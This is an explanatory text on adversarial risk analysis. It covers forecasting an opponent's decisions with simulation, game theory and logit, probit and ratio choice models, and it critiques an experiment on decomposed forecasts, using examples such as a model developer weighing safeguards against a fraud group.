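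Rios and Rios Insua's own example leaves more room for error. A government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing its choice. The government thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the attackers can analyse its decision. It models their analysis as far as what they believe it expects them to do, and uses a flat distribution for that. It gives the other 0.2 to attackers whose reasoning it can't model, but who it thinks will put the chance of marshals at about 75%. The simulation gives a 0.84 probability of an attempt by the analytical attackers and 0.39 by the others, for a weighted average of 0.75. With the example's utilities, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31, so the government could be quite wrong about the mix of attackers and still choose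 correctly.

A sequential game can involve the same guessing if part of the defence is secret. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, an attacker watches a defender move resources between two sites but does not know how much each site started with. Each started with half, and the defender believes that the attacker overestimates the first site's share. Her best move is to shift 15% of the total from the first site to the second. The second site then holds 65% of her resources, and he attacks it with a probability of 0.94. If she moved much more, he would realise that the first site was weak.

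If the defender moves again after the attacker, the attacker also has to guess that second move. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) describes an organisation that installs controls, an employee who then decides whether to abuse his access, and the organisation's response. The employee can see the controls, but he has to predict the response.

### When game theory gives the same forecast

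The usual solution to a game with Harsanyi's private types is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which assigns a plan to every type of every player so that no type can expect to gain by changing only its own plan.

In the sequential game, this method gives the defender the same forecast and the same best defence as ARA if her own distribution serves as the probabilities of the types, as Banks and colleagues prove. The opponent sees the defence, so each type can find his best action without any opinion about the defender. The probability of an action is the total probability of the types for whom it is best, and ARA computes the same total when it counts draws. If the fraud group could see whether monitoring was on, both methods would give a 75% chance of an attempt without it and zero with it.

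The agreement with ARA holds only for Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Plain Nash equilibrium assumes that the opponent's utilities and beliefs are known, so it led to level 8 in Ekin and colleagues' example, while ARA led to level 9.

When the moves are hidden, each type's best action depends on what he expects the defender to do, and in equilibrium that expectation must be correct. If the developer always monitored, the group would expect it and never try, so she would waste $100,000. If she never monitored, the group would try 75% of the time, and she would do better to monitor. In the only equilibrium, she monitors with probability 0.5 and the group tries with probability 0.25, which leaves her indifferent between monitoring and not.

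ARA has no such requirement. Suppose messages on a criminal forum lead her to think that the group puts *q* between 0 and 0.4. Her forecast is then 55%, and she should certainly monitor. The equilibrium would be a better guide if the same group had faced her many times and learned how often she monitors. In a first encounter, the group has had no chance to learn this, but the equilibrium still assumes that it knows.

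Joshi and colleagues also point out that ARA needs fewer distributions than Bayesian game theory. In a simultaneous game with *n* players, ARA needs *n* − 1, one for each opponent's action, while Bayesian game theory needs *n*(*n* − 1). With five players, that is 4 compared with 20. ARA's advantage is smaller than these counts suggest, however, because each of its distributions may rest on several levels of further judgements.

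### Uncertainty about how he decides

A forecaster who is unsure how her opponent decides can take a weighted average of the forecasts from different models. Banks and colleagues give the example of giving one-third weight to each of habit, level-1 thinking and an equilibrium. In the monitoring example, the three forecasts are 30%, 55% and 25%, and their average is 37%. This is above the 25% threshold for monitoring, so she should monitor.

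*Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos, 2016) uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the ways of deciding that best predicted the opponent's past behaviour. If the group tries, the weights become proportional to 0.30, 0.55 and 0.25, so the probability of level-1 thinking rises from 33% to 50%. The probability that another group that decides in the same way will try rises from 37% to 41%. For the same group it should rise much further, because the attempt is also evidence about its threshold. A level-1 group that tried must have a threshold below 0.52, and it will try again unless its circumstances or expectations change.

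In the convoy problem, the commander cannot be sure what her opponent did, since a disappointing intersection may just have been worth less than she thought. Banks and colleagues therefore have her split each observation between the two types of opponent according to how likely each type is. She starts with one imaginary observation of each type. If what she finds makes it 70% likely that he is the unsophisticated type, she adds 0.7 to that type's count and 0.3 to the other's. The probability of the unsophisticated type then rises from 0.5 to 1.7/3, or about 0.57.

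They tested this in simulations on 100 random networks of 36 intersections. The commander's average reward was about 70 with no opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent raised her reward by nearly 5 points when there was one and lowered it by about the same amount when there wasn't. The gain probably overstates the method's benefit, since the simulated opponent always belonged to one of the two types she was considering, and a real one might belong to neither.

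If the opponent simply follows habit, the forecaster can count his past actions directly. The *Dirichlet-multinomial* model gives each action a starting count αᵢ and adds the number of times xᵢ that he has taken it:

p(aᵢ) = (αᵢ + xᵢ) / Σⱼ(αⱼ + xⱼ)

Suppose she starts with counts of 1 for the new model, 2 for an older model and 1 for an open-weight model. Over the last six releases, the group chose the new model three times, the older one twice and the open-weight one once. Her forecast for the new model is (1 + 3)/(4 + 6), or 40%, compared with 50% from the data alone. If she had been ten times as sure of her starting view, with counts of 10, 20 and 10, the forecast would be 13/46, or 28%.

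This is still a base rate, though one specific to a single opponent, so it does not change when the developer tightens her safeguards. It works best as the level-0 part of a mixture, or for predicting what an opponent does when his situation stays the same.

### From the forecast to the choice of defence

The defender now treats the opponent's action as one more uncertain event. For each defence she calculates:

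ψ(d) = Σₐ p(a | d) × Σₛ u(d, s) × p(s | d, a)

Here *u* is her own utility and p(s | d, a) is her own probability of each outcome. She picks the defence with the highest ψ.

In the hand calculation, suppose that a successful fraud campaign would cost the developer $2 million, and that she puts the group's real chance of success at 0.2 now and 0.1 with the safeguard. Her expected loss is 0.281 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $112,500, without the safeguard and 0.125 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $25,000, with it. The safeguard is therefore worth $87,500 against this group, minus any harm the group does after switching to another tool.

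If she had kept the forecast at 28.1% with or without the safeguard, she would have valued the safeguard at only $56,250. The other $31,250 of its value comes from deterrence, which a fixed forecast leaves out. With the midpoint forecast of zero, she would have valued the safeguard at nothing.

Ríos Insua and colleagues work through an example in which a user can connect to a site by a safe route that costs €150,000, by a risky route that costs nothing, or by the risky route with a €50,000 security key. They forecast an attack with a probability of 0.66 on the unprotected route and 0.23 on the protected one, and the key is the best choice. Given their utilities, the safe route would be better than the key only if the probability of an attack on the protected route were above about 0.79. A break-even figure like this is often more useful to the defender than a more precise forecast, because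 she can ask her experts whether the true probability could be that high.

### What the computation costs

With two defences and two actions, the simulation takes a moment on any computer. The trouble starts when both sides divide resources among several targets. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, lets each side split its forces in steps of 10%, and uses more draws and a larger set of outcomes as targets are added:

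| Targets | Options for each side | Computations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | Over 1 million |
| 3 | 66 | Over 4 billion |
| 4 | 286 | 8 trillion |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 quadrillion |

The full calculation took 26 minutes for two targets and was impractical for three. El-Amine's alternative takes a few samples of every option, then uses most of the remaining samples on the options that look best. This took 1 minute for two targets, 24 minutes for three, under five hours for four and 44 hours for five. It found the best defence each time, which El-Amine could confirm because he had chosen an example with a known exact solution.

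Ekin and colleagues' method takes a random walk through combinations of choices and outcomes instead of going through every option. The walk tends to stay longer where the utility is higher, so the option it visits most often is the best one. If each average uses 1,000 draws, ordinary simulation needs about 20 million samples for ten defences and two attacks, and about 10 billion for a hundred of each. The formula for the random walk does not contain the number of options, but the walk still has to run long enough to settle, and two defences of nearly equal value are hard to tell apart.

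A forecaster can often simplify the problem before using either method. Banks and colleagues note that an action has zero probability if another is better for the opponent, whatever his utilities and whatever the defender does. The forecaster can drop such actions, then drop any defences that made sense only against them.

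## Turning judgements into probabilities with logit, probit and ratio models

Simulation needs a range for every unknown, but an expert on the fraud group may offer only two best guesses, for example that the group puts its chance of success at 0.6 and that its action threshold is 0.4. Under these guesses, a group that maximises expected utility would certainly try. Few forecasters would want to report a probability of 1 from two guesses. Discrete choice models give less extreme probabilities by adding a random term to the utility of each option.

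### From a random term to a formula

Let *c* be the chance of success that the group gives itself and *t* its threshold. These are also its utilities for trying and for not trying. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) divides utility into a part that the researcher knows, apart from some parameters, and a part that she treats as random:

- Utility of trying: *c* + ε₁
- Utility of not trying: *t* + ε₀

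The group tries if ε₀ − ε₁ is less than *c* − *t*. The probability of this depends on the distribution of the random terms.

If both terms are normal, their difference is normal too. With σ as the standard deviation of the difference, this gives the *probit* model:

P(try) = Φ((*c* − *t*)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The gap between 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.2, so if σ is also 0.2, the forecast is Φ(1), or 0.84.

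The *logit* model uses the Gumbel distribution, an extreme-value distribution with one peak and a longer tail on the right. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, motivates it by supposing that an option's utility depends mainly on the best of many things it might offer. The probability that an option with known utility *v* turns out to be worth less than *x* is exp(−e^(−λ(*x* − *v*))), where λ is the scale parameter. To find the chance that the group tries, take each value *x* that trying might have, multiply its probability density by the probability that not trying is worth less than *x*, and integrate. Substituting *z* = e^(−λ*x*) makes the integral easy:

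P(try) = ∫₀^∞ e^(λ*c*) × exp(−*z*(e^(λ*c*) + e^(λ*t*))) d*z* = e^(λ*c*) / (e^(λ*c*) + e^(λ*t*))

With more than two options, the denominator has one such term for each option. Machine-learning researchers call this formula softmax, and game theorists call it quantal response when they use it to model a player's choices.

In 1959, Duncan Luce instead began with an axiom about how the probability of choosing an option from a short list relates to the probability of choosing it from a longer one. From it he derived a *ratio rule*, in which each option's probability is its share of the total utility. Paté-Cornell and Guikema's method for terrorist threats uses a version of this rule.

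| Rule | Formula | Forecast for *c* = 0.6, *t* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 if *c* > *t*, 0 if *c* < *t* | 1 |
| Ratio | *c*/(*c* + *t*) | 0.60 |
| Unscaled logit (λ = 1) | 1/(1 + e^(−(*c* − *t*))) | 0.55 |
| Logit with λ = 5 | 1/(1 + e^(−5(*c* − *t*))) | 0.73 |
| Probit with σ = 0.2 | Φ((*c* − *t*)/0.2) | 0.84 |

All of these rules put the forecast above 0.5 when *c* is greater than *t* and below 0.5 when *c* is smaller. They differ only in how far from 0.5 they put the forecast, but a developer could easily make different decisions at 0.55 and 0.84.

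### What the scale parameter does

Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows what happens at the extremes of λ. As λ falls to zero, every option becomes equally likely, whatever its utility. As λ grows without limit, the best option's probability approaches 1, and logit becomes expected utility maximisation. Probit approaches the same two limits as σ grows and shrinks, respectively.

Gomez and colleagues used logit without a scale parameter, which amounts to setting λ to 1. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, this keeps every forecast between 0.27 and 0.73. Even if the group were certain of success and willing to act at any odds (*c* = 1 and *t* = 0), the forecast would be only e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The range is this narrow because the difference between the two random terms has a standard deviation of π/(λ√3), which is 1.81 when λ is 1. That is almost twice the distance between certain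 failure and certain success, so the noise outweighs any difference the expert's judgements can make.

Logit and probit give similar probabilities when their random terms have the same spread. The probit in the table has a standard deviation of 0.2. A logit with the same standard deviation has a λ of about 9 and gives 0.86 instead of 0.84. The relative difference is larger for unlikely actions, because the logit's random terms have heavier tails. If the group's estimate were 0.6 *below* its threshold, the probit would give 0.001 and the matching logit 0.004.

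The scale matters even more when a developer wants to know what a safeguard would achieve. In the earlier hand calculation, the group's estimate of success lay between 0.2 and 0.6 and its threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, and the safeguard lowered the estimate by 0.1. The difference between two such ranges has a standard deviation of 0.163, which can serve as σ. The other two rules use only the midpoints:

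| Method | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation or geometry | 28.1% | 12.5% | 15.6 |
| Probit with σ = 0.163 | 27.0% | 11.0% | 16.0 |
| Ratio | 44.4% | 37.5% | 6.9 |
| Unscaled logit | 47.5% | 45.0% | 2.5 |

Probit gives nearly the same result as the full calculation. Unscaled logit makes the safeguard look almost useless as a deterrent, although nothing the experts said about the group supports that conclusion.

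The ratio rule has a different weakness, which is that its probabilities depend on where the utility scale starts. A utility scale has no natural zero, so a forecaster could just as well give failure and success utilities of 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The two options in the main example would then be worth 1.6 and 1.4, and the ratio rule would give 0.53 instead of 0.60. The logit and probit probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the difference between the options' utilities, which is still 0.2.

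The probit formula in the preprint by Gomez and colleagues needs correcting before use. It divides the gap by σ², which they define as the variance of the difference, instead of by the standard deviation σ. With a gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula divides by 0.04 and gives Φ(5), which is practically certain, instead of 0.84. Its result also depends on the units. If the same judgements were in percentage points, the gap would be 20 and the variance 400, and the forecast would drop to 0.52. The correct formula gives 0.84 in either unit.

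The slip may not have affected Gomez and colleagues' results. They assigned values of σ² according to how much each participant claimed to know about the subject, rather than asking participants for a standard deviation, and any positive number can serve as a divisor. But the formula would mislead a forecaster who entered a standard deviation she had elicited. She should compare it with the 2025 journal version and with the source code they posted in March 2024.

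### Ignorance or inconsistency

The random terms can represent either the forecaster's ignorance or the group's own inconsistency, which are the two senses of random utility. The formula and the forecast of 0.84 are the same in both cases.

The two interpretations give different forecasts when the group faces the same choice again at the next release. If the randomness is all due to the forecaster's ignorance, the group will do whatever it did before, so the chance that it tries both times is still 0.84. If it is all due to the group's inconsistency, the group in effect draws new random terms, and the chance is 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71. After seeing one attempt, the forecaster should therefore be certain of another if the randomness is all ignorance, but give it a probability of only 0.84 if it is all inconsistency.

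Usually both ignorance and inconsistency are present. If they are independent, their variances add, so ignorance with a standard deviation of 0.16 and inconsistency with one of 0.12 give a σ of 0.2. Perfect intelligence that confirmed the gap of 0.2 would remove the ignorance, leaving a σ of 0.12 and raising the forecast to Φ(0.2/0.12), or 0.95.

Economists often use a third interpretation, in which the randomness comes only from who happens to be picked. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) explains that they mostly fit random utility models to the combined choices of many people, each of whom may be perfectly rational. This interpretation suits a question about "any group like it", where 0.84 would mean that 84% of such groups try, but it does not justify assuming that a single group chooses at random.

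*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people choosing between risky options are consistent about 75–85% of the time. If everyone picked their preferred option at the same rate in every question, that rate would be 85–92%. A criminal group that plans for weeks may well choose more consistently than people answering a series of questions about lotteries.

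Chen and Liu also separate errors due to inattention or mood from preferences that really change with circumstances. This helps a forecaster because she can't predict a lapse of attention, but she can lower her estimate of the fraud group's threshold if she learns that a bank has closed the group's accounts.

### Combining several experts

The formulas of Gomez and colleagues combine two judgements from one expert. With several experts, an analyst also has to pool their judgements, and the result can depend on whether the analyst does this before or after applying the formulas.

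Suppose that three experts put the gap between the group's chance of success and its threshold at 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The forecaster can average the gaps and then apply a rule, or apply the rule to each expert's gap and then average the three forecasts:

| Rule | Average the gaps first | Apply the rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.33 |
| Probit with σ = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Logit with λ = 5 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
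| Unscaled logit | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The average gap is 0.033, just above zero, so expected utility predicts an attempt with certainty, even though two of the three experts expect none. The order matters less under the other rules, because a small change in the gap does not flip the forecast from 0 to 1.

Courts face a similar problem. Suppose that a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and he broke it. One of three judges accepts both points, the second accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant did what the alleged contract forbade. Two of the three judges accept each point, but only one would find him liable. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls voting on the points the premise-based procedure and voting on the verdict the conclusion-based procedure.

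A forecaster can avoid the problem by pooling whole distributions instead of single numbers. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes the property, shared by some pooling methods, that an event gets the same probability whether one pools the experts' distributions first or works out each expert's probability first. Ordinary averaging of probabilities has this property. If each expert gives a distribution for the gap, the forecaster can average the distributions and find the share above zero, or find each expert's share above zero and average those, and get the same result.

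However, she must keep each expert's two judgements together. Suppose the first expert puts *c* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.3, the second says 0.4 and 0.5, and the third says 0.2 and 0.3. The three gaps are the same as before. If she draws the chances of success and the thresholds independently, *c* is greater than *t* in five of the nine possible pairs. The forecast rises from 0.33 to 0.56 because some of those pairs combine one expert's chance of success with another's lower threshold.

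Averaging the gaps can still make sense if each expert sees the same true gap with independent error, because the average is then a better estimate than any one of the three. But the estimates are so far apart that their average has a standard error of about 0.13, and a probit with σ set to that value gives a probability of about 0.6, not 1. If the experts instead have different theories of the group, the true gap is more likely to be near 0.3 or near −0.1 than in between, so she should apply the rule before averaging.

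Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest computing each expert's ARA probabilities first and then combining them, for instance with Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Gomez and colleagues also applied the rule first, then averaged the forecasts of the participants whose answers were coherent on all three of the study's questions.

Averaging experts' probabilities is right only if the experts are answering the same question. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sorts rules for combining probabilities by what the inputs mean. If two experts give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 that the fraud group will try, their average is 0.55. If 0.3 and 0.8 are instead the probabilities that two different groups will try, and the groups decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.86.

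### Near-identical options

Suppose now that the group will certainly use some model and is choosing between the developer's new one and an open-weight one. The two have equal utility, so logit gives each a probability of 1/2. Then another company releases an open-weight model that is almost identical to the first. Logit now gives each of the three a probability of 1/3, so the forecast for the developer's model falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the group has gained nothing new. A more sensible forecast would be 1/2 for the developer's model and 1/4 for each open-weight model.

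The cause is a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In logit, the ratio between the probabilities of two options is e^(λ(*v*₁ − *v*₂)), which does not depend on the other options. The ratio rule has the same property. Textbooks usually illustrate the problem with commuters who can drive or take a blue bus and are then also offered a red bus.

Logit can also mislead when an option is removed, because it reallocates the lost probability in proportion to the other options' shares, regardless of which are good substitutes. If the forecast is 1/2 for the new model and 1/4 for each of the two open-weight models, and one open-weight model disappears, logit keeps the two-to-one ratio between the new model and the remaining open-weight one. The new model's probability therefore rises to 2/3, even though the group could switch to the other open-weight model. A developer who relied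 on this forecast would misjudge displacement.

*Nested logit* groups similar options together. The group first chooses between the new model and open-weight models in general, and then picks a particular open-weight model. Each stage has its own scale parameter, λ for the choice between nests and λₙ for the choice within the open-weight nest. If each open-weight model has utility *v*, the nest as a whole is worth *v* + ln 2/λₙ. The extra term reflects the small advantage of being able to pick whichever of the two happens to suit better. The lecture slides in EPFL's *Nested logit models* derive a formula for the buses that carries over directly:

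P(new model) = 1/(1 + 2^(λ/λₙ))

If λₙ equals λ, this is 1/3, as in plain logit. It is 0.41 if λₙ is twice λ and 0.48 if λₙ is ten times λ. It approaches 1/2 as the group comes to see the two open-weight models as interchangeable. Betancourt also describes a version in which an option can belong partly to several nests. That would suit an open-weight model that a company hosts behind its own safeguards.

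*Mixed logit* lets the utilities vary. The forecaster draws a set of utilities, applies the logit formula to it, repeats this many times and averages the results. This resembles the ARA simulation, except that in each draw the opponent's best option is only the most likely choice rather than a certain one. Suppose the group prefers each open-weight model to the new model by nine to one in half of the draws, and the reverse in the other half. With one open-weight model, the forecast for the new model is 50%. Adding the near-copy makes the new model's probability 1/19 in the first half of the draws and 9/11 in the second, for an average of 44%. Stronger preferences would bring this average closer to 50%.

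Plain ARA simulation can have the same problem. If the forecaster draws three utilities independently from the same distribution, each model comes out best in a third of the draws. She can avoid this by drawing one utility for both open-weight models and adding only a small difference between them. Probit can do the same by letting the random terms of similar options move together. With three or more options, it has no simple formula for the choice probabilities, so it is hard to fit to data, though easy to simulate from.

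Betancourt points out that data from a single, fixed list of options cannot show which options are close substitutes. The forecaster needs to see what opponents chose before and after the list changed, for example when a provider withdrew a model. Without such evidence, the forecaster must also ask experts how to group the options into nests.

### Fitting a model to past choices

When analysts have records of similar decisions, they can estimate the scale parameter λ by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose fraud groups faced a gap of 0.2 in ten past decisions and went ahead in seven. If *p* is the probability of going ahead, the likelihood of those ten decisions is *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³, which is highest when *p* is 0.7. Logit gives 0.7 when λ × 0.2 equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the estimate of λ is about 4.2.

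Had the analysts put the gap at 0.4 instead, they would have estimated λ at 2.1. The product would still be 0.85 and the predicted probability would be the same, so we cannot tell from these data which pair of numbers is right. Bierlaire makes this point when he writes that the scale parameter "is not identified from data". Many analysts therefore set λ to 1 and let the estimated utilities absorb the scale. This is harmless when the utilities are estimated from the same data, but it causes the trouble with unscaled logit when they come from an expert on a fixed scale of 0 to 1.

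A fixed scale also lets analysts estimate λ separately. Chen and Liu set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then fit the rest of the utility function and the size of the errors together. As a simple example, suppose criminal groups with the same threshold went ahead in 10 of 20 decisions when they rated their chances at 0.5, and in 16 of 20 when they rated them at 0.7. The best fit is a threshold of 0.5 and a λ of ln 4/0.2, or about 6.9. But analysts have to estimate these ratings, and if the true ratings were 0.55 and 0.65, λ would be twice as large.

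Small samples leave λ very uncertain. In the example with ten decisions, the likelihood is 0.0022 at the best value of λ and 0.0010 when λ is zero, so the data are nearly half as likely under a coin toss as at that best value. If the groups had gone ahead all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising with λ and there would be no best value. A forecaster can deal with this by giving λ a prior distribution. Chen and Liu get more out of limited data by assuming that the chooser is averse to risk, but that assumption could be badly wrong for an attacker, such as the risk-seeking cybercriminal in one of the examples by Ríos Insua and colleagues.

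Applying a λ fitted to one kind of opponent to another is also risky. Logit expresses every effect relative to the size of the random term, and Fillmore-Patrick argues in *The Logit Model Measurement Problem* that its results therefore shouldn't be compared as measurements. A λ estimated from students in a laboratory partly reflects how careful those students were. Betancourt adds that people may choose differently when a choice is hypothetical, which is a reason to prefer records of real attacks to role-playing exercises when both exist.

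### Choosing a rule

A forecaster who has ranges for both inputs should simulate the opponent's choice directly, since a formula would only approximate the result. If she has two best guesses and a rough idea of how far off they might be, she should use probit and ask the expert for the standard deviation of the gap, σ. Logit is more convenient when there are several options or past choices to fit, and she can set λ to 1.8/σ to match a given σ.

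Unscaled logit and the ratio rule are poor tools for comparing safeguards, because the size of a safeguard's estimated effect depends on an arbitrary scale or zero point. They can still score reasonably well on single questions, because probabilities near 0.5 limit the penalty when experts are often wrong. Gomez and colleagues found no large difference in accuracy between these two rules and probit. Expected utility applied to single best guesses is the rule to avoid, unless both guesses are practically certain and the opponent is known to be consistent.

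When nobody can say what λ should be, the defender can find the value at which her decision would change. Suppose the group's estimate of success is 0.2 below its threshold, and a defence is worth buying only if the chance of an attempt is above 25%. The logit model gives a chance of 27% if λ is 5 and 14% if λ is 9, and the defence is worth buying only if λ is below about 5.5. That value corresponds to a σ of 0.33, so she can ask her experts whether their estimate of the 0.2 gap could easily be wrong by that much.

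## Does the decomposition improve forecasts?

A formula can turn two judgements about an opponent into a probability, but the forecaster still needs to know whether the result is better than the probability she would have given straight away. Gomez and colleagues put this to the test with 96 people in Spain in April 2019. Each participant forecast three decisions by well-known people over the next 30 days:

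- Would Theresa May, then the British prime minister, call an election?
- Would the chief executive of Coca-Cola announce a cannabis-based drink?
- Would the tennis player Rafael Nadal take part in a hard-court competition?

None of the three was anyone's enemy, but ARA does not require that.

### The experiment

For each question, the participants did four tasks in the same order:

1. Give the probability that the person will act (the direct forecast).
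2. Give the lowest chance of success at which the person would act (the action threshold).
3. Give the person's chance of success.
4. Give the probability from the first task again, changing it if they wished.

The participants gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, spent about ten minutes on each topic and rated their knowledge of it on a five-point scale. Their pay depended on their probabilities and on what happened. Most were ordinary employees, and about half had been to university.

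The third task's Spanish wording was about what chance May *really* had of winning. This departs from the method because it encourages participants to give their own estimate instead of May's. Participants who thought May overrated her chances had no way to express this.

A participant who puts the chance of success above the threshold should also give a direct forecast above 0.5. Gomez and colleagues report how often this happened as percentages of the 288 answers (96 people and three questions), from which the counts follow:

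| | Chance of success below threshold | Chance of success above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast below 0.5 | 118 (41%) | 51 (18%) |
| Direct forecast above 0.5 | 35 (12%) | 84 (29%) |

The direct forecast agreed with the participant's own decomposed judgements in 202 cases, or 70%, but answers with the same totals would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. Only 35 of the 96 participants were consistent on all three questions.

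Gomez and colleagues then combined each participant's threshold and chance of success with four of the rules: expected utility, the ratio rule, unscaled logit and probit, which they label ARA. The last three had better average Brier scores than the direct forecasts, and expected utility had a worse one. The 95% credible interval for each of the four differences excluded zero.

These results favour decomposition, though Gomez and colleagues concede that "the predictive quality is not that good". About half of the recomposed forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 would have.

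### How the three questions turned out

The article does not give the outcomes, but the answer to all three questions was no. May announced her resignation on 24 May 2019 without having called a general election, and the next one came that December under her successor. Nadal played on clay in April and May, when the main tour is on clay every year, and did not return to hard courts until August. Coca-Cola announced no cannabis drink. Its chief executive had told analysts in October 2018 that the company had no plans "at this stage" to sell products with CBD, a compound found in cannabis (CNN, 2018).

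Someone who gave each of the three events a probability of 0.1 would therefore have scored 0.01, and someone who gave each 0.3 would have scored 0.09. The best score Gomez and colleagues report is 0.194, for an average of selected participants. Giving each event a probability of 0.44 would have earned about the same score.

A low forecast such as 0.1 was reasonable beforehand, not just in hindsight, at least for two of the questions. British general elections come every three or four years, so a random 30-day window has about a 2% chance of containing the decision to call one. The Brexit crisis made an election more likely than usual in 2019, but hardly twenty times more likely. For the Nadal question, anyone who looked at the tour calendar could have given a probability near zero, but the decomposition does not prompt people to look at it. They had to think about how well he would do and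 how good his chances would need to be, and a great player has good chances on any surface.

Nobody acted, so every forecast below 0.5 was on the right side. In the table, the direct forecasts were on the right side in 169 of 288 cases (59%), and the decomposed judgements in 153 (53%). When the two fell on different sides of 0.5, the direct forecast was right 51 times and the decomposition 35 times. These counts are slightly approximate because Gomez and colleagues treated each answer as a small range, and a gap of 16 cases could be luck. Still, decomposition improved the average Brier score without being on the right side more often.

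### The pull towards 0.5

A little algebra explains how this can happen. Let *d* be the forecast minus 0.5, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The Brier score is then:

Brier score = 0.25 + *d*² − *y* × *d*

The term *d*² penalizes any move away from 0.5. The term *y* × *d* is a credit if the move was in the right direction and a further penalty if it was in the wrong one. People who know nothing get no credit on average, so they do best by keeping *d* small. If they choose forecasts at random between 0 and 1, *d*² averages 1/12 and they score 0.33. If somebody then moves all their forecasts halfway towards 0.5, they score 0.27, although they know no more than before.

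Unscaled logit does something similar to everyone. Its narrow range, from 0.27 to 0.73, caps the *d*² penalty at about 0.053, while a direct forecast of 0 or 1 incurs a penalty of 0.25. To see how much this could matter, suppose that every direct forecast was 0.3 away from 0.5, and that every chance of success was 0.3 away from the threshold. Logit turns a gap of 0.3 into a forecast only 0.074 away from 0.5. With the shares of right and wrong answers from the experiment, the average scores would be:

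| Forecast | On the right side of 0.5 | Distance from 0.5 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59% | 0.3 | 0.288 |
| Expected utility | 53% | 0.5 | 0.469 |
| Unscaled logit | 53% | 0.074 | 0.251 |
| Direct, moved towards 0.5 | 59% | 0.074 | 0.243 |

The first three rows are in the same order as in the experiment, with logit best, the direct forecasts second and expected utility last. But in this example the decomposed judgements are less informative than the direct ones, and logit does better only because its probabilities are less extreme. When the direct forecasts are made equally moderate, they do better than logit.

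Gomez and colleagues noticed part of this effect. They observe that recomposition helped the worst respondents and harmed the best, most strongly with logit. They also explain that probit lowered the average score for people who said they knew little by moving their forecasts towards 0.5. They count this as a benefit of recomposition, and in practice it is, because overconfident forecasters need correcting, but this correction doesn't require a model of the opponent's decision.

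The experiment therefore lacks a control, which is a direct forecast shrunk by the same amount as the recomposed one. If *f* is the direct forecast, the shrunk version is:

0.5 + *k* × (*f* − 0.5)

The analyst picks *k* so that both methods have the same average *d*², which she can do without looking at the outcomes. Any remaining difference in score must then come from how much the forecasts lean towards what happened. For probit, *k* should also be smaller for participants who rated their knowledge as low, because that rating set the spread.

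This would take little work, since Gomez and colleagues have made their data public. The table of right and wrong answers suggests that the shrunk direct forecasts would do at least as well as the recomposed ones. They could still do worse, because participants whose decomposed judgements pointed the right way may also have put a wider gap between the two numbers.

Even a favourable result would rest on only three events, because all 96 people forecast the same ones. The credible intervals therefore indicate how another 96 people might do on these questions, but very little about how people would do on others. If May had called an election, a third of the answers would have switched between right and wrong. All three answers were also no, so any rule that happens to lower people's forecasts would appear to improve them.

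Some features of the experiment may have worked against decomposition, such as the wording of the third task and the participants' lack of special knowledge about the person they were forecasting. A fraud analyst who had followed a group for two years might judge the group's threshold much better. So the experiment gives her little reason to expect decomposition to improve her forecasts, and no reason to expect it to worsen them.

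### Second thoughts and averages

Gomez and colleagues report two further improvements. First, the exercise seems to have made people think. In the fourth task, 69% of participants kept their original direct forecast, but those who changed it improved their Brier score by 0.05 on average. Lowering a forecast from 0.50 to 0.45 for an event that did not happen improves the score by almost that much.

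Gomez and colleagues attribute the gain to reflection on the threshold and the chance of success. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that answered the direct question twice with ten minutes of another task in between. People may improve their answers just because they are asked again, and those who chose to revise may have been the ones who answered carelessly the first time. If about three in ten forecasts changed, the average gain across all forecasts would be only about 0.015.

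The other improvement is the score of 0.194 for the average recomposed forecast of the 35 fully consistent participants. Averaging forecasts lowers Brier scores by itself. If two people give 0.9 and 0.1 for an event that doesn't happen, they score 0.81 and 0.01, an average of 0.41, but the average of their forecasts is 0.5, which scores 0.25. The fair comparison is with the score of the average direct forecast of the same 35 people, and also with that of all 96.

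It is also unclear whether consistent participants are better forecasters. If every participant had the same 70% chance of being consistent on each question, about 35% of them would have been consistent on all three by luck, and 36.5% actually were. The direct forecast and the decomposition agreed in 202 answers, of which 118 (58%) were on the right side of 0.5, no better than the direct forecasts as a whole.

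### Acting out the conflict

Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing their method with role-playing, in which people act out a conflict and the forecaster uses their decision as the forecast. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tried role-playing on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a strike threat by American football players and a company's internal argument over whether to buy new steel plants. Each player received one role and a description of the situation. The players met in groups, usually for up to an hour, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Most were students with no experience of the roles.

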